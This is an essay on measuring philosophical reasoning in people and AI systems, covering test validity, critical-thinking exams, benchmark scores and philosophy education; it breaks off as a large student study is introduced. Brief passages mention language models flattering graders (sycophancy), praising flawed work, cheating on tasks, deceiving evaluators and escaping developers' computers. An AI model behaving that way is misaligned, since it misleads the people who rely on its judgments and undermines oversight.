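# Measuring skill at philosophical reasoning in people and AI systems

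## What is to be measured, and what makes a measurement good

Philosophical reasoning means making, criticising and weighing arguments about questions that no observation, calculation or proof can settle. Examples include whether people have free will and many of the questions researchers debate when trying to make artificial intelligence safe. Teachers grade this kind of reasoning in essays. AI researchers now test it in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Some of them call it conceptual reasoning, a term that also covers questions outside academic philosophy. Both groups face the same difficulty, because a test normally compares answers with the right ones, and nobody knows the right answers to these questions.

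### Conceptual questions and the skill they call for

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one where nobody has realistic access to a true answer or a widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Free will is a clear example. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are spread, doesn't qualify, however hard it is, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Voting rules raise both kinds of question. Which properties a fair rule should have is a conceptual question, but whether a given list of properties contradicts itself is a matter for proof.

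The definition allows for a true answer that nobody can discover. For example, there may well be a fact about whether a given language model is conscious. The requirement that argument makes progress presumably excludes matters of pure taste.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, draws the line in nearly the same place, but classifies research by how it can be checked, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity took an enormous conceptual step, but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check it by prediction and mathematics. A question's classification can also change. Some early worries about deceptive AI systems rested on argument alone until the systems became capable enough for experiments.

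Skill at conceptual questions includes drawing distinctions. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, combines the claim that only consequences matter with a claim about how to add them up, and an objection to the second claim may not affect the first. The skill also includes producing counterexamples. Philosophers who define knowledge as justified true belief have to deal with Gettier cases, in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck.

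Philosophical reasoning also involves finding hidden premises, a skill that matters in laboratories too. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 essay found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, roughly 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The commenter suggested that one figure rested on an unstated assumption, apparently that a messenger has been reabsorbed once it disappears from the gap between nerve cells. Biologists can test that suggestion once someone has made it, but on a conceptual question they would have only the arguments for it.

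The last component is judging how much an objection damages a view. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob writes a critique that tries to refute it. Bob might bring up trolley problems, in which most people's intuitions respond to more than the consequences, or he might point out that utilitarian sums break down when utilities are infinite. People can agree that both replies are sensible without having decided whether utilitarianism is true. The trolley reply challenges a more central part of the view but always depends on intuition. The infinity reply is easy to make rigorous but becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues therefore rate centrality (how much the attacked point matters to the position) separately from strength (how well the attack on that point succeeds), and multiply the two to get a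 score. A critique with a strength of 0.6 against a point with a centrality of 0.5 scores 0.3.

The example also reflects their main bet, that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They concede that this is hard to justify theoretically, but they observe that philosophers who disagree in large debates often agree on which arguments are important, even though few of those debates have been settled.

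Several other things can pass for this skill. One is knowledge of philosophy, since a student may be able to recite Gettier's cases but not invent a new one. Another is fluency, since a polished paragraph can contain no objection at all. A third is persuasiveness, since an argument may persuade through rhetoric, and most studies of AI persuasion have used untrained readers. Finally, a test-taker may work out what the grader believes and repeat it. Language models have a known tendency to do this, which researchers call sycophancy. The same commenter reported that models praised a piece of work that contained a conceptual confusion. It is harder for a reader to check a model's verdict that nothing is missing than to check a flaw it points out.

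### Why a measure is wanted for AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and much of it resembles ordinary science. Researchers can count how often a model cheats on a task, change the training and count again. Other parts offer nothing to count, such as critiques of schemes that nobody can yet test, accounts of how a future system might go wrong, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that the difficulty lies in what researchers want to measure, because nobody can safely put a very capable system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge what the results imply. They must also judge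 how independent the results are, because ten experiments that share one mistaken assumption are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Researchers disagree about how much purely conceptual work the field needs. Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to require it, but is cautiously optimistic that developers won't need major conceptual advances to build AI systems that can do expert-level alignment research.

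Many researchers hope to hand more of this work to AI systems, so they need to know how well the systems do it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that training relies on plentiful data and dependable feedback, so models tend to be worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify. To improve the skill, developers first have to measure it. Human approval is a poor measure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval leaves a model with the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences a later experiment exposes such errors, but by the time anyone discovers that a safety assessment was over-optimistic, the developer may already have released the system.

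### Which philosophical problems AI systems will face

A narrower worry is about the philosophy that AI systems will have to do themselves in the course of other work. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) starts from how philosophers analyze a concept such as knowledge. They have intuitions about familiar cases, propose a general account, test it on strange cases, and revise the account or the intuitions until the two fit. AI systems will have to extend human concepts in much the same way to situations unlike anything in their training data.

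Manipulation is the main example. Brainwashing is plainly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify, and a system that can predict how each phrasing will move its listener will constantly face hard cases. Often it cannot ask a person to decide, because the case may be too complicated for the person to follow or there may be no time. The person's answer may also depend on how the question is worded, in which case the system steers the person by choosing the wording. Carlsmith expects similar trouble with honesty and with policy decisions that are hard to reverse, such as early rules for settling space. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, is on the list because a wrong approach to it could have terrible effects in conflicts and negotiations between AI systems.

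Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes the essay in a personal capacity, rejects several stronger versions of the idea that alignment needs philosophy. Carlsmith thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and do not go rogue, not an AI fit to rule the universe, whose values would have to come out exactly right after unlimited reflection. On this view, a concept such as honesty has to survive only the pressure that a particular system will actually put on it, not unlimited optimisation. That pressure may be lower if the system treats honesty as a constraint instead of trying to be as honest as possible. Carlsmith also argues that people do not have to answer the great questions about consciousness or ethics now, or even know how they would answer them, and that it takes no subtle philosophy to recognise the worst behaviour, such as killing everyone or escaping from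 the developer's computers, as bad.

The essay's distinction between capability and disposition is important for anyone building a test, because a test score is mainly evidence of capability. A system may be able to do philosophy in a way that humans would endorse on reflection and still not do it when it matters. Carlsmith thinks advanced systems will acquire the capability sooner or later and worries more about the disposition.

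The standard is also open to challenge. Carlsmith writes "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to a new case, only a way that people would accept as their own. A commenter on the essay replied that people disagree so widely that much of human philosophy must be wrong, and that developers must therefore either impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce them all. Carlsmith grants part of this and compares "whose philosophy?" to the older question of whose values an AI should serve. Measurement is still possible, but because philosophers disagree among themselves, a score based on one group of experts' judgments reflects only that group's standards.

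### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person makes it. If two professors grade the same twenty essays and put them in nearly the same order, their grading is reliable. But the grades may still not measure philosophical skill, since both professors may be rewarding length. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended skill. Shepard (2016) reports that the joint standards of three American professional bodies tie validity to a particular interpretation and proposed use of the scores. By that definition, an essay exam could be valid for admitting students to a philosophy course but invalid for deciding which AI system should write safety cases.

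Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. Content evidence shows that the tasks cover the whole skill. A test of fallacy-spotting alone would not, because it leaves out inventing counterexamples. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between different measures of the same skill, such as how well people rate critiques and how well they write them. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with measures of something else, such as vocabulary or memory for who said what. A known-groups comparison checks that people with a reputation for the skill outscore people without one. For example, doctoral students in philosophy should outscore new undergraduates. Predictive evidence connects scores with later performance. If a test works, the people who do well on it this year should write the objections that their colleagues still take seriously five years later.

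Makers of AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, often supply little evidence that their measurements are good. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The reviewers recommend testing the relevant knowledge separately and adjusting reasoning scores for it, so that the scores don't also measure knowledge.

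That advice is hard to follow. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The researchers also tried to predict individual answers, assuming first that one ability lay behind a pair of benchmarks and then that two did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming a second ability improved prediction by 0.011 for pairs that mixed reasoning with knowledge and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. These results show no sign of a boundary between reasoning and knowledge. The method can find a boundary where one exists, since the gain was 0.062 between benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and benchmarks for refusing too much.

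Given the results of Desai and colleagues, a high score on a benchmark labelled "reasoning" is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. The results do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model, because better models tend to be better at everything, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor before comparing.

Their result on scoring formats is an even bigger problem for tests of argument. A shared format (multiple choice, exact match or an AI grader, meaning a language model that scores the answers) predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they compared AI graders with all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the concept's contribution disappeared. Two tests of conceptual reasoning that both use an AI grader could therefore correlate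 well because of the grader.

### Agreement, chance and noise

When people do the grading, reliability depends largely on inter-rater agreement, which is how closely the grades match when people grade the same work independently. The percentage of matching grades can be very misleading because some grades match by chance. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, two observers each say yes to 20 of 100 cases. They agree on 4 yeses and 64 noes, or 68% of the cases. Two people who each said yes at random 20% of the time would also be expected to agree on 68% of the cases (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8).

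Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The formula, in the notation of the University of Michigan's *Appendix B (Cohen’s Kappa)*, is

κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

where Pr(a) is the observed agreement and Pr(e) the agreement expected by chance. The York observers get a kappa of 0. Now suppose that two graders each accept half of a set of arguments and agree on 70% of them. Chance alone would give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The percentages in the two examples are almost the same, and yet one pair of graders shares some standard of judgment and the other pair shares none. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement.

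Noise in the grades also limits what a validity study can find. In the standard model of testing, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. If the errors on two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

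If two tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, their scores can correlate at no more than √0.56, or about 0.75, even if both measure the same skill. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then suggest a true correlation of about 0.80. Someone who didn't correct for unreliability might reject a sound test for lack of convergent evidence, or conclude that two noisy tests of one skill measure different skills.

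Noise in the standard of comparison lowers the ceiling, the best score a perfect test-taker could get. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the ceiling is roughly 85 out of 100 on LMCA, a set of expert-rated critiques used to test AI models.

### Three standards for a test

A test needs a standard to score answers against. An answer key is the cleanest standard, and conceptual subjects allow more use of one than their definition suggests, because logic can settle some of their questions. For example, nobody knows the probability that a given model is conscious, but it is a mistake to rate "conscious and suffering" as more probable than "conscious". Such a key tests only part of the skill, since someone can be perfectly consistent and still argue badly.

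Experts can rate the arguments themselves, but their ratings vary from rater to rater and reflect any biases the raters share. A rubric, a set of written rules for what to look for and what each score means, can reduce the variation, but raters who overlook the same things will still agree with one another.

The remaining standard is to check answers against later events. An examiner can grade old forecasts against what happened, or look back at safety cases for systems that companies have since put to low-risk use. These results come slowly, and only for questions that later events can answer. They never come in ethics, where an examiner can see what philosophers eventually agree on, but, as Carlsmith observes, whether they are right to agree is a different question.

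## Using existing tests of critical thinking and logic

Employers, universities and law schools already test reasoning on a large scale, and an evaluator who could use one of their tests would save years of work. These tests come with answer keys or scoring guides, norms for comparing one person with others, and in some cases decades of published studies. Many publishers say their tests measure critical thinking, roughly the careful evaluation of claims and arguments. Such a test is suitable for measuring conceptual reasoning only if its questions require the same skill and its scoring gives higher marks to people who have it.

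### The definition behind the tests

*Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reports how 46 experts, about half of them from philosophy departments, agreed on a definition of critical thinking for a committee of the American Philosophical Association. They used the Delphi method, in which a coordinator sends experts written questions, circulates the replies without names so that nobody defers to a famous colleague, and repeats the process until the experts largely agree. The panel took six rounds, from February 1988 to September 1989.

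The panel defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" and listed six core skills. Interpretation is working out what something means. Analysis is finding the conclusion, reasons and unstated assumptions in an argument. Evaluation is judging how credible the claims are and how well they support the conclusion. Inference is drawing conclusions and thinking of alternatives. Explanation is stating and defending one's own reasoning, and self-regulation is checking and correcting it.

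A test that covered the panel's whole definition would cover much of the reasoning that conceptual questions require. The panel's description of evaluation includes raising objections and judging whether they reveal a serious weakness, and its examples of explanation include writing a paper in defence of a position. But the panel warned that some skills are easier to test than others, and one of its assessment specialists thought that self-regulation was extremely hard to assess on paper, because it consists of applying the other skills to one's own thinking.

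Nearly two thirds of the experts held that a critical thinker must by definition have certain traits, such as open-mindedness, while about a third counted only skills. Later data suggest that skills and traits need separate tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* describes a study of almost 8,000 American students in which scores for the two correlated only weakly.

Facione (2020), in *Top 10 Critical Thinking FAQs*, says that experts can agree on a definition of critical thinking and have done so. Liu, Frankel and Roohr (2014), in *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, a review for the testing organisation ETS, found no settled definition. One definition, from the psychologist Diane Halpern, is the use of skills that make a desirable outcome more likely. This works well for decisions about money or health, but not for arguments about free will, which have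 no outcome to check.

### What test-takers do

The seven best-known candidates differ mainly in whether people choose an answer or write one.

| Test | Task | Length | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson-Glaser (full forms) | Judge conclusions, assumptions and arguments | 80 questions, 40–60 minutes | Answer key |
| California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST) | Answer questions about short scenarios | 34 questions, 45 minutes | Answer key |
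| Cornell, Level Z | Judge deductions, evidence, sources, definitions and assumptions | 52 questions, 50 minutes | Answer key |
| Ennis-Weir | Write a critique of a letter | Nine paragraphs, 40 minutes | Grader with a scoring guide |
| Halpern | Respond to 25 everyday scenarios | Untimed; about 20 or 60–80 minutes | Key; also graded answers in the long form |
| LSAT logical reasoning | Choose one of five answers about a short argument | Two scored sections of 35 minutes | Answer key |
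| GRE Analytical Writing | Write an essay on a general issue | 30 minutes | Trained rater and software |

The Watson-Glaser test dates from the 1930s, and employers and the legal profession use it to select applicants. *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test* (Possin, 2014) goes through its five sections. In the inference section, test-takers read a few facts and mark each proposed conclusion as true, probably true, probably false, false, or impossible to judge for lack of data. In the other four sections, they choose between two answers to say whether a speaker takes something for granted, whether a conclusion follows necessarily, whether a conclusion follows beyond reasonable doubt, and whether an argument is strong or weak.

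Of the 80 questions, 64 have two options and 16 have five, so someone answering at random would get about 35 right on average (16 × 1/5 + 64 × 1/2), or 44%. Possin reports that a sceptic who refused to accept anything as a good reason would score 45% or 46%, depending on the form. A score in the forties is therefore almost no evidence of how a person reasons.

Facione wrote the CCTST, basing it on the Delphi definition. One question describes a small boy who wishes for the sun to come up, watches it rise and concludes that his wishing caused it. The test-taker has to pick the best account of his mistake. The Cornell test's Level Z, for university students and other adults, adds questions about planning experiments and choosing definitions.

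People taking the Ennis-Weir read a fictional letter to a newspaper that argues for a ban on overnight street parking. They write a paragraph on each of the letter's eight numbered arguments, saying whether the argument is good and why, and a ninth paragraph on the letter as a whole. A grader gives up to three points for each of the first eight paragraphs and up to five for the last, and can subtract a point for a bad paragraph. Of the seven tests, this one is the most similar to writing a critique of a philosophical position.

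The long form of the Halpern assessment combines written answers with choices, rankings and ratings, so examiners can compare what people can produce with what they can recognise.

LSAT logical reasoning questions require candidates to identify, for example, the assumption an argument needs, the flaw in it, or the fact that would most weaken it. Since 2024 these questions have filled two of the three scored sections. By contrast, when ETS shortened the GRE in September 2023, it dropped the Analytical Writing essay in which candidates criticised somebody else's argument. A trained rater and a computer program score the remaining essay. Liu and colleagues explain that essay-scoring software of this kind evaluates the quality of the writing, including its argumentation, whereas programs for short answers check the content. An original idea in plain prose may therefore add little to the software's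 score.

### Reliability and the claimed subskills

Test makers usually report internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to different questions on a test correlate. The CCTST's makers reported 0.68 to 0.70 for the whole test. Level Z averages 0.67 in the studies its co-author Ennis collected in *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests*. When people took Level Z twice, their two scores correlated at 0.79 on average. These figures are moderate; the verbal and quantitative parts of the GRE reached 0.92 in the 1990s.

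Essay scores are noisier. Liu and colleagues report a reliability of 0.43 for the hour-long written part of another college test, the CLA+. Reliability is low partly because an hour is only enough time for one or two tasks, and partly because graders disagree.

Publishers often also sell separate scores for the subskills, which have weaker support. An outside study of the CCTST found internal consistencies between 0.21 and 0.51 for its subscales, and one of the Watson-Glaser found values from 0.17 to 0.74. A meta-analysis of 60 studies of the Watson-Glaser found a single factor, meaning that people's results on its five sections rose and fell together closely enough for one score to summarise them. Its publisher, Pearson, has since merged three of the sections into one category, "drawing conclusions", but still offers each test-taker a report on three areas and suggests using it to see where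 the person needs support. A manager who sends someone on a course because of one low subscore could be responding to measurement error.

Ennis replies that critical thinking has many dimensions, so nobody should expect a broad test of it to be very consistent internally. The argument uses the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test made k times as long with similar questions:

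predicted reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the present figure. A part with 13 questions and a reliability of 0.60 would reach 0.86 if it grew to 52 questions. Ennis applied the formula to seven parts of Level Z, and the predictions ran from 0.83 to 0.97. The actual test of 52 questions scored only 0.76. If every question measured the same ability, the whole test should have done about as well as the lengthened parts. Ennis admits to stretching the formula beyond its original purpose, and the data come from only 40 graduate students. Questions within a part also share a format, which could make the answers go together without any separate skill. The seven parts of Level Z may well measure different things, but this is thin evidence for it.

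### General ability and what the scores predict

A bigger problem is that these tests overlap heavily with tests of general academic ability. Halpern found correlations of 0.58 with the verbal SAT (the US college admission test), 0.50 with the mathematics SAT and 0.59 with the former analytical section of the GRE. In one study reviewed by Liu and colleagues, 198 education students took both the Watson-Glaser and the Ennis-Weir. Scores on the two tests correlated less with each other (0.37) than with the verbal SAT (0.43 for the Watson-Glaser and 0.40 for the Ennis-Weir).

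Two tests of critical thinking should correlate more strongly with each other than with a general test like the SAT, but these results show the opposite. Noise could explain part of this pattern, because random error weakens correlations less when one of the tests is long and reliable, like the SAT. If both critical thinking tests had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for random error would raise the correlation between them from 0.37 to about 0.53. Even then, they would share only about 28% of their variation (0.53²), so an evaluator can't treat them as interchangeable.

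The scores predict grades to varying degrees. Liu and colleagues list a correlation of 0.45 between CCTST scores and college grades, and of 0.30 between Watson-Glaser scores and course grades. For Level Z, Ennis found correlations with grades ranging from −0.02 to 0.60. The highest came from Cornell University, where Ennis believes teachers commonly reward critical thinking. That explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone had measured what the teachers rewarded before looking at the correlations.

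*Understanding the Relationship Between Critical Thinking and Job Performance* (Ejiogu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) found that Watson-Glaser scores were related to supervisors' ratings of several aspects of performance. The same team had earlier reported a study of this kind with 84 government analysts, in which the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 after correcting for noise in the ratings. A study of everyday decisions in 131 students and other adults found that people with higher Halpern scores reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives. The correlation was −0.38, so Halpern scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in reported outcomes.

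General ability could explain all of these results. Clever people tend to get better grades, do better at work and avoid some kinds of trouble, whether or not they have a distinct skill at critical thinking. Researchers therefore need to test how much critical thinking scores add to predictions based on general ability. Liu and colleagues report that few studies had done this, and that the study of everyday decisions had not. One study of 78 dental hygiene students comes closer. It found that CCTST scores predicted results in the national licensing exam more consistently than age, previous grades or hours of college study did. But college grades are only a rough measure of general ability.

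The overlap also makes group comparisons hard to interpret. For example, philosophy majors do unusually well on the LSAT and the verbal GRE, but Prinzing and Vazquez point out in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* that they may have been good at such tests before they chose philosophy.

### Disputes over the answer keys

All of these statistics depend on the answer keys being correct, but some keyed answers are plainly wrong. One Watson-Glaser form describes a school system with 52 classes of 10 to 40 pupils each, and the key lists as a valid conclusion that the system has at least 550 pupils, when the description guarantees only 520. Later forms dropped the question.

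More often the problem is the standard of proof. In the inference section, "true" means that a conclusion follows beyond reasonable doubt, but people trained in logic may reserve it for conclusions that could not possibly be false. Possin thinks the test's own authors make this mistake in their sample question about 200 young teenagers who gave up a weekend for a conference on race relations and world peace. The conclusion that the group was more interested in social problems than most people their age is marked only "probably true", because some may just have wanted a weekend away. Possin argues that this possibility does not create reasonable doubt, so the answer should be "true".

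According to Possin, critics make the same kind of mistake. One question describes a Mr Brown, who was fined six times in a month for keeping his pool hall open too late. The keyed answer is that staying open late was probably sometimes to his advantage. Four specialists in critical thinking objected that the data were insufficient, because someone else might have been responsible. Possin defends the keyed answer, arguing that their explanations are conceivable but far-fetched and don't account for Brown's readiness to admit guilt. If specialists can't agree on the answer, a candidate who doesn't choose the keyed one has not necessarily reasoned badly.

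Training in formal logic can lower scores in another way. In one question, test-takers are told that all members of an orchestra enjoy playing classical music and practise for long hours. According to the answer key, it follows that some musicians who practise for long hours enjoy classical music. In modern logic, a statement about all members of a group can be true when the group is empty, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Possin accepts the key because a charitable reader would assume that the orchestra has members, but he wants the directions to explicitly allow such assumptions.

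The section on strong and weak arguments goes further and settles an ethical question in its directions, which tell test-takers to read "should" as meaning that an action would promote the general welfare of people in the United States. Under this rule, an argument from individual rights can count as weak because it isn't about welfare. People who follow the directions can still do well, but the section measures how well they reason from one moral theory. The rule also doesn't always give a clear answer. In the answer key, the tax burden is a weak reason against a farm subsidy, but Possin replies that a subsidy paid from already heavy taxes might lower total welfare.

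Pearson argues in its manual that the test's passages resemble what people read at work, in class and in newspapers, and that the task by its nature requires critical thinking. Possin replies that this assumes what Pearson needs to show. A panel of experts in reasoning could have checked the questions and answers, but Possin found no record of one. According to the manual, experienced item writers and psychologists wrote the newest questions.

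The CCTST has drawn similar complaints. Groarke could not get the official key from the distributor, so the criticisms in *What's Wrong with the California Critical Thinking Skills Test?* rest on what the intended answers appear to be. Some of the criticisms are convincing. One question treats "Ezernians tell lies" as equivalent to saying that anyone who is Ezernian is a liar. In ordinary English such statements allow exceptions, so "lions eat meat" is still true if one lion is vegetarian. Another question gives the heights of several people and asks what information must be added to show that Y is shorter than J. The intended answer would be enough, but other facts would be too, so none of them must be added.

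Other objections from Groarke are weaker. In one question, children who attended preschool scored 50 to 60 on a school readiness test, while those who didn't averaged 32 and all came from poor families. Groarke doubts the intended answer, that attendance correlates with readiness, because family income may be the real cause. But attendance would still correlate with readiness if richer families both used preschools and prepared their children better.

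Facione and colleagues defended the CCTST by showing that students scored higher on it after taking critical thinking courses. Groarke calls this circular, because people can't use the test to show that the courses work and also use the courses to show that the test works. The courses and the test might share a bias towards introductory logic. Ennis uses similar evidence for the Cornell tests, but as one part of an argument to the best explanation, in which he also weighs rival explanations. That is reasonable, but a shared bias would be one of those rivals, and higher scores on the same kind of question can't rule it out.

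### How a careful answer can lose the mark

The following invented question, in the style of the Watson-Glaser, shows how a hidden assumption can reverse the meaning of an answer.

> A town library stopped charging late fees in January. In the next twelve months, readers brought back 30% more overdue books than in the previous twelve.
>
> Proposed conclusion: Readers with overdue books became more likely to return them.
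>
> (A) True (B) Probably true (C) Insufficient data (D) Probably false (E) False
>
> Keyed answer: B

The answer key depends on the unstated assumption that about the same number of books became overdue in both years. Suppose that 1,000 books were overdue in the first year and readers eventually returned 800 of them. Without fees, readers had less reason to return books on time, so 2,000 books became overdue in the second year and readers returned 1,040. Returns rose by 30%, but the share of overdue books that came back fell from 80% to 52%. A test-taker who thinks of this will choose C and lose the mark.

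Possin's defence of the pool hall question doesn't help here, because it is quite plausible that people would return their books later once lateness cost nothing. The question's author could add that the number of overdue books stayed the same, but then the question would no longer reward anyone for noticing the gap. A person who always answers "insufficient data" would also choose C, so the evaluator needs to know the reason for the answer to tell whether the person reasoned carefully.

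Ennis recognises that a beginner may be justified in calling a conclusion true when a more sophisticated person would call it only probably true, and a very sophisticated person may think the evidence insufficient. Ennis therefore asks which way the evidence points, or which of two statements is more credible. For sections that depend on background beliefs, Ennis also provisionally counts any agreement with the key above 85% as mastery. This is fair to thoughtful people who disagree with the key, but the test then can't rank two people, or two AI systems, that score 90% and 97% on those sections.

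Interviewing test takers is a more direct remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy praises the *Test on Appraising Observations*, for which Norris and King interviewed roughly 100 students to learn why they chose their answers. They revised the questions until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong answers from poor thinking. Few test makers have done as much to check what answers show about a student's thinking. However, the test covers only one narrow skill, judging which of two reported observations deserves more belief.

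### AI scores on LSAT-type questions

AI developers have reported their models' LSAT scores for several years. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 163 on a scale from 120 to 180, higher than about 88% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 149, around the 40th percentile. But GPT-4 did not improve on GRE Analytical Writing, where both models scored 4 out of 6, close to the average for people. In 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got more than 90% of LSAT questions right. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so LSAT-type questions do little to distinguish them.

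A near-perfect score still shows that a system can find the gap in a short argument, at least when the question is new. But it supports fewer conclusions about a system than about a person, most obviously because of practice. A keen applicant may work through several dozen old exams, while a language model may have read most of the published questions, along with explanations of the answers. Remembering particular questions is only part of the advantage. OpenAI found that some of its LSAT questions had been in GPT-4's training data, but the model did no worse on the others. A system can also learn test writers' habits from thousands of examples, such as which flaws they favour and how they word wrong answers.

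Such shortcuts can work well. In 2020 researchers at the National University of Singapore published ReClor, a collection of 6,138 questions from the LSAT and the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. Language models could answer many of them from the answer options alone. The researchers separated 440 such questions from the rest of their 1,000-question test set. Models of the time did well on those 440 and far worse on the others. Current models are so capable that we can't assume they depend on the same shortcuts, but a score alone doesn't show how much of a system's performance came from them.

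Interpreting human scores also depends on facts about people. An admissions officer can infer from a high LSAT score that an applicant will probably cope with long cases and unfamiliar problems, because these abilities tend to go together in people and researchers have compared scores with later grades. Evaluators can't assume that those correlations hold for a language model, whose strengths may be distributed differently. They would have to test whether models with higher LSAT scores also write better critiques. The effect of shared formats that Desai and colleagues found is a reason for caution.

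### Open questions, new distinctions and long arguments

Short tests with an answer key exclude most philosophical questions by design. *Critical Thinking about Critical Thinking Tests* lists judgments about sensitive moral topics and the discovery of underlying metaphysical assumptions as things such tests cannot cover, because people disagree too much about the answers for anyone to write a key. Ennis reports that neither Cornell test includes value judgments. A test-taker can show that a conclusion about punishment doesn't follow from its premises, but never has to decide how much weight to give those premises.

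New distinctions are just as hard to reward. A multiple-choice question can check whether someone recognises a distinction its author had in mind, but it has no option for one the author missed, as the library example shows. Ennis accepts that multiple-choice tests tend to neglect the creative side of critical thinking, including framing hypotheses, definitions and good questions.

Liu and colleagues cite evidence that written and multiple-choice questions on the same content rank people very similarly, with average correlations above 0.9. This is a serious argument for multiple-choice questions, which are also much cheaper to score. One early estimate was about $30 for ten written answers and one cent for equally reliable multiple-choice questions. But those correlations come from content that fits both formats, so they don't show whether multiple-choice scores would predict performance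 on tasks that have no multiple-choice version, such as proposing a better definition of manipulation. The Ennis-Weir and Halpern tests do require writing, but only brief answers about parking rules and everyday decisions.

Long arguments don't fit into any of these tests. LSAT candidates have less than a minute and a half for each logical reasoning question. Cooper and colleagues' raters took 5 to 15 minutes on average to judge a single critique of a short position. A philosophical article may run to 30 pages and fail because a word means one thing on page 3 and another on page 20, which a reader can only catch by keeping track of the whole argument.

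## Whether studying philosophy raises scores

If a test measures philosophical reasoning and philosophy courses teach it, students should score higher after taking them. American philosophy departments have long advertised their majors' high rankings on the LSAT and the verbal section of the GRE, the general admission test for graduate school. But rankings don't show how much the courses helped students (a training effect) and how much the people who chose philosophy already differed from those who didn't (a selection effect).

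### Why the rankings settle little

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf tried to separate the effect of studying philosophy from students' existing ability by looking at scores from before college. He found that students who intended to major in philosophy did well on admission tests such as the SAT, but that actual philosophy majors did even better, relative to other fields, on tests taken after college. Metcalf attributed the rise to studying philosophy.

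Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez reject this comparison in their 2024 review, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* The SAT figures group students who plan to major in philosophy with those who plan to study religion or theology, while the later figures list philosophy separately. In a later report by Prinzing and Vazquez, *The impact of philosophy education on intellectual traits*, only 165 of the 1,623 students who completed a philosophy major had planned to when they arrived at college, so the "before" and "after" groups consist mostly of different people. Also, only some students go on to take the GRE or LSAT. If the best philosophy students take them, along with many average students from other fields, philosophy will rise in the rankings even if nobody has learned anything.

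Prinzing and Vazquez also looked for selection directly by giving a short reflection test to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina. Each question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people say that a runner who passes the person in second place is now first, but the runner is now second. The students gave more correct answers than American adults at every level of education, including those with graduate degrees. On general questionnaires about open-mindedness and intellectual humility, they scored about the same as everyone else. Selection may therefore explain all of philosophers' lead on reflection tests, but it less obviously explains their lead in open-mindedness.

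Better evidence comes from following students over time. Kerem Oktar and colleagues asked students in an ethics course and a psychology course about twelve moral controversies, such as eating meat and abortion, at the start and end of a semester. The ethics students changed their views more, and said they had come to rely less on intuition and more on analysis. That suggests a training effect, but people can change their minds without reasoning better. Prinzing and Vazquez analysed other questionnaires from the same study and found no increase in openness to evidence.

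Their review found no strong evidence either way. They also pointed out that learning often fails to transfer from one subject to another, so philosophy courses might make people better only at philosophy. In that case, even excellent teaching would leave GRE scores unchanged.

### The study of half a million students

A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*. They used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students answered questions at the start of their first year and at the end of their last.

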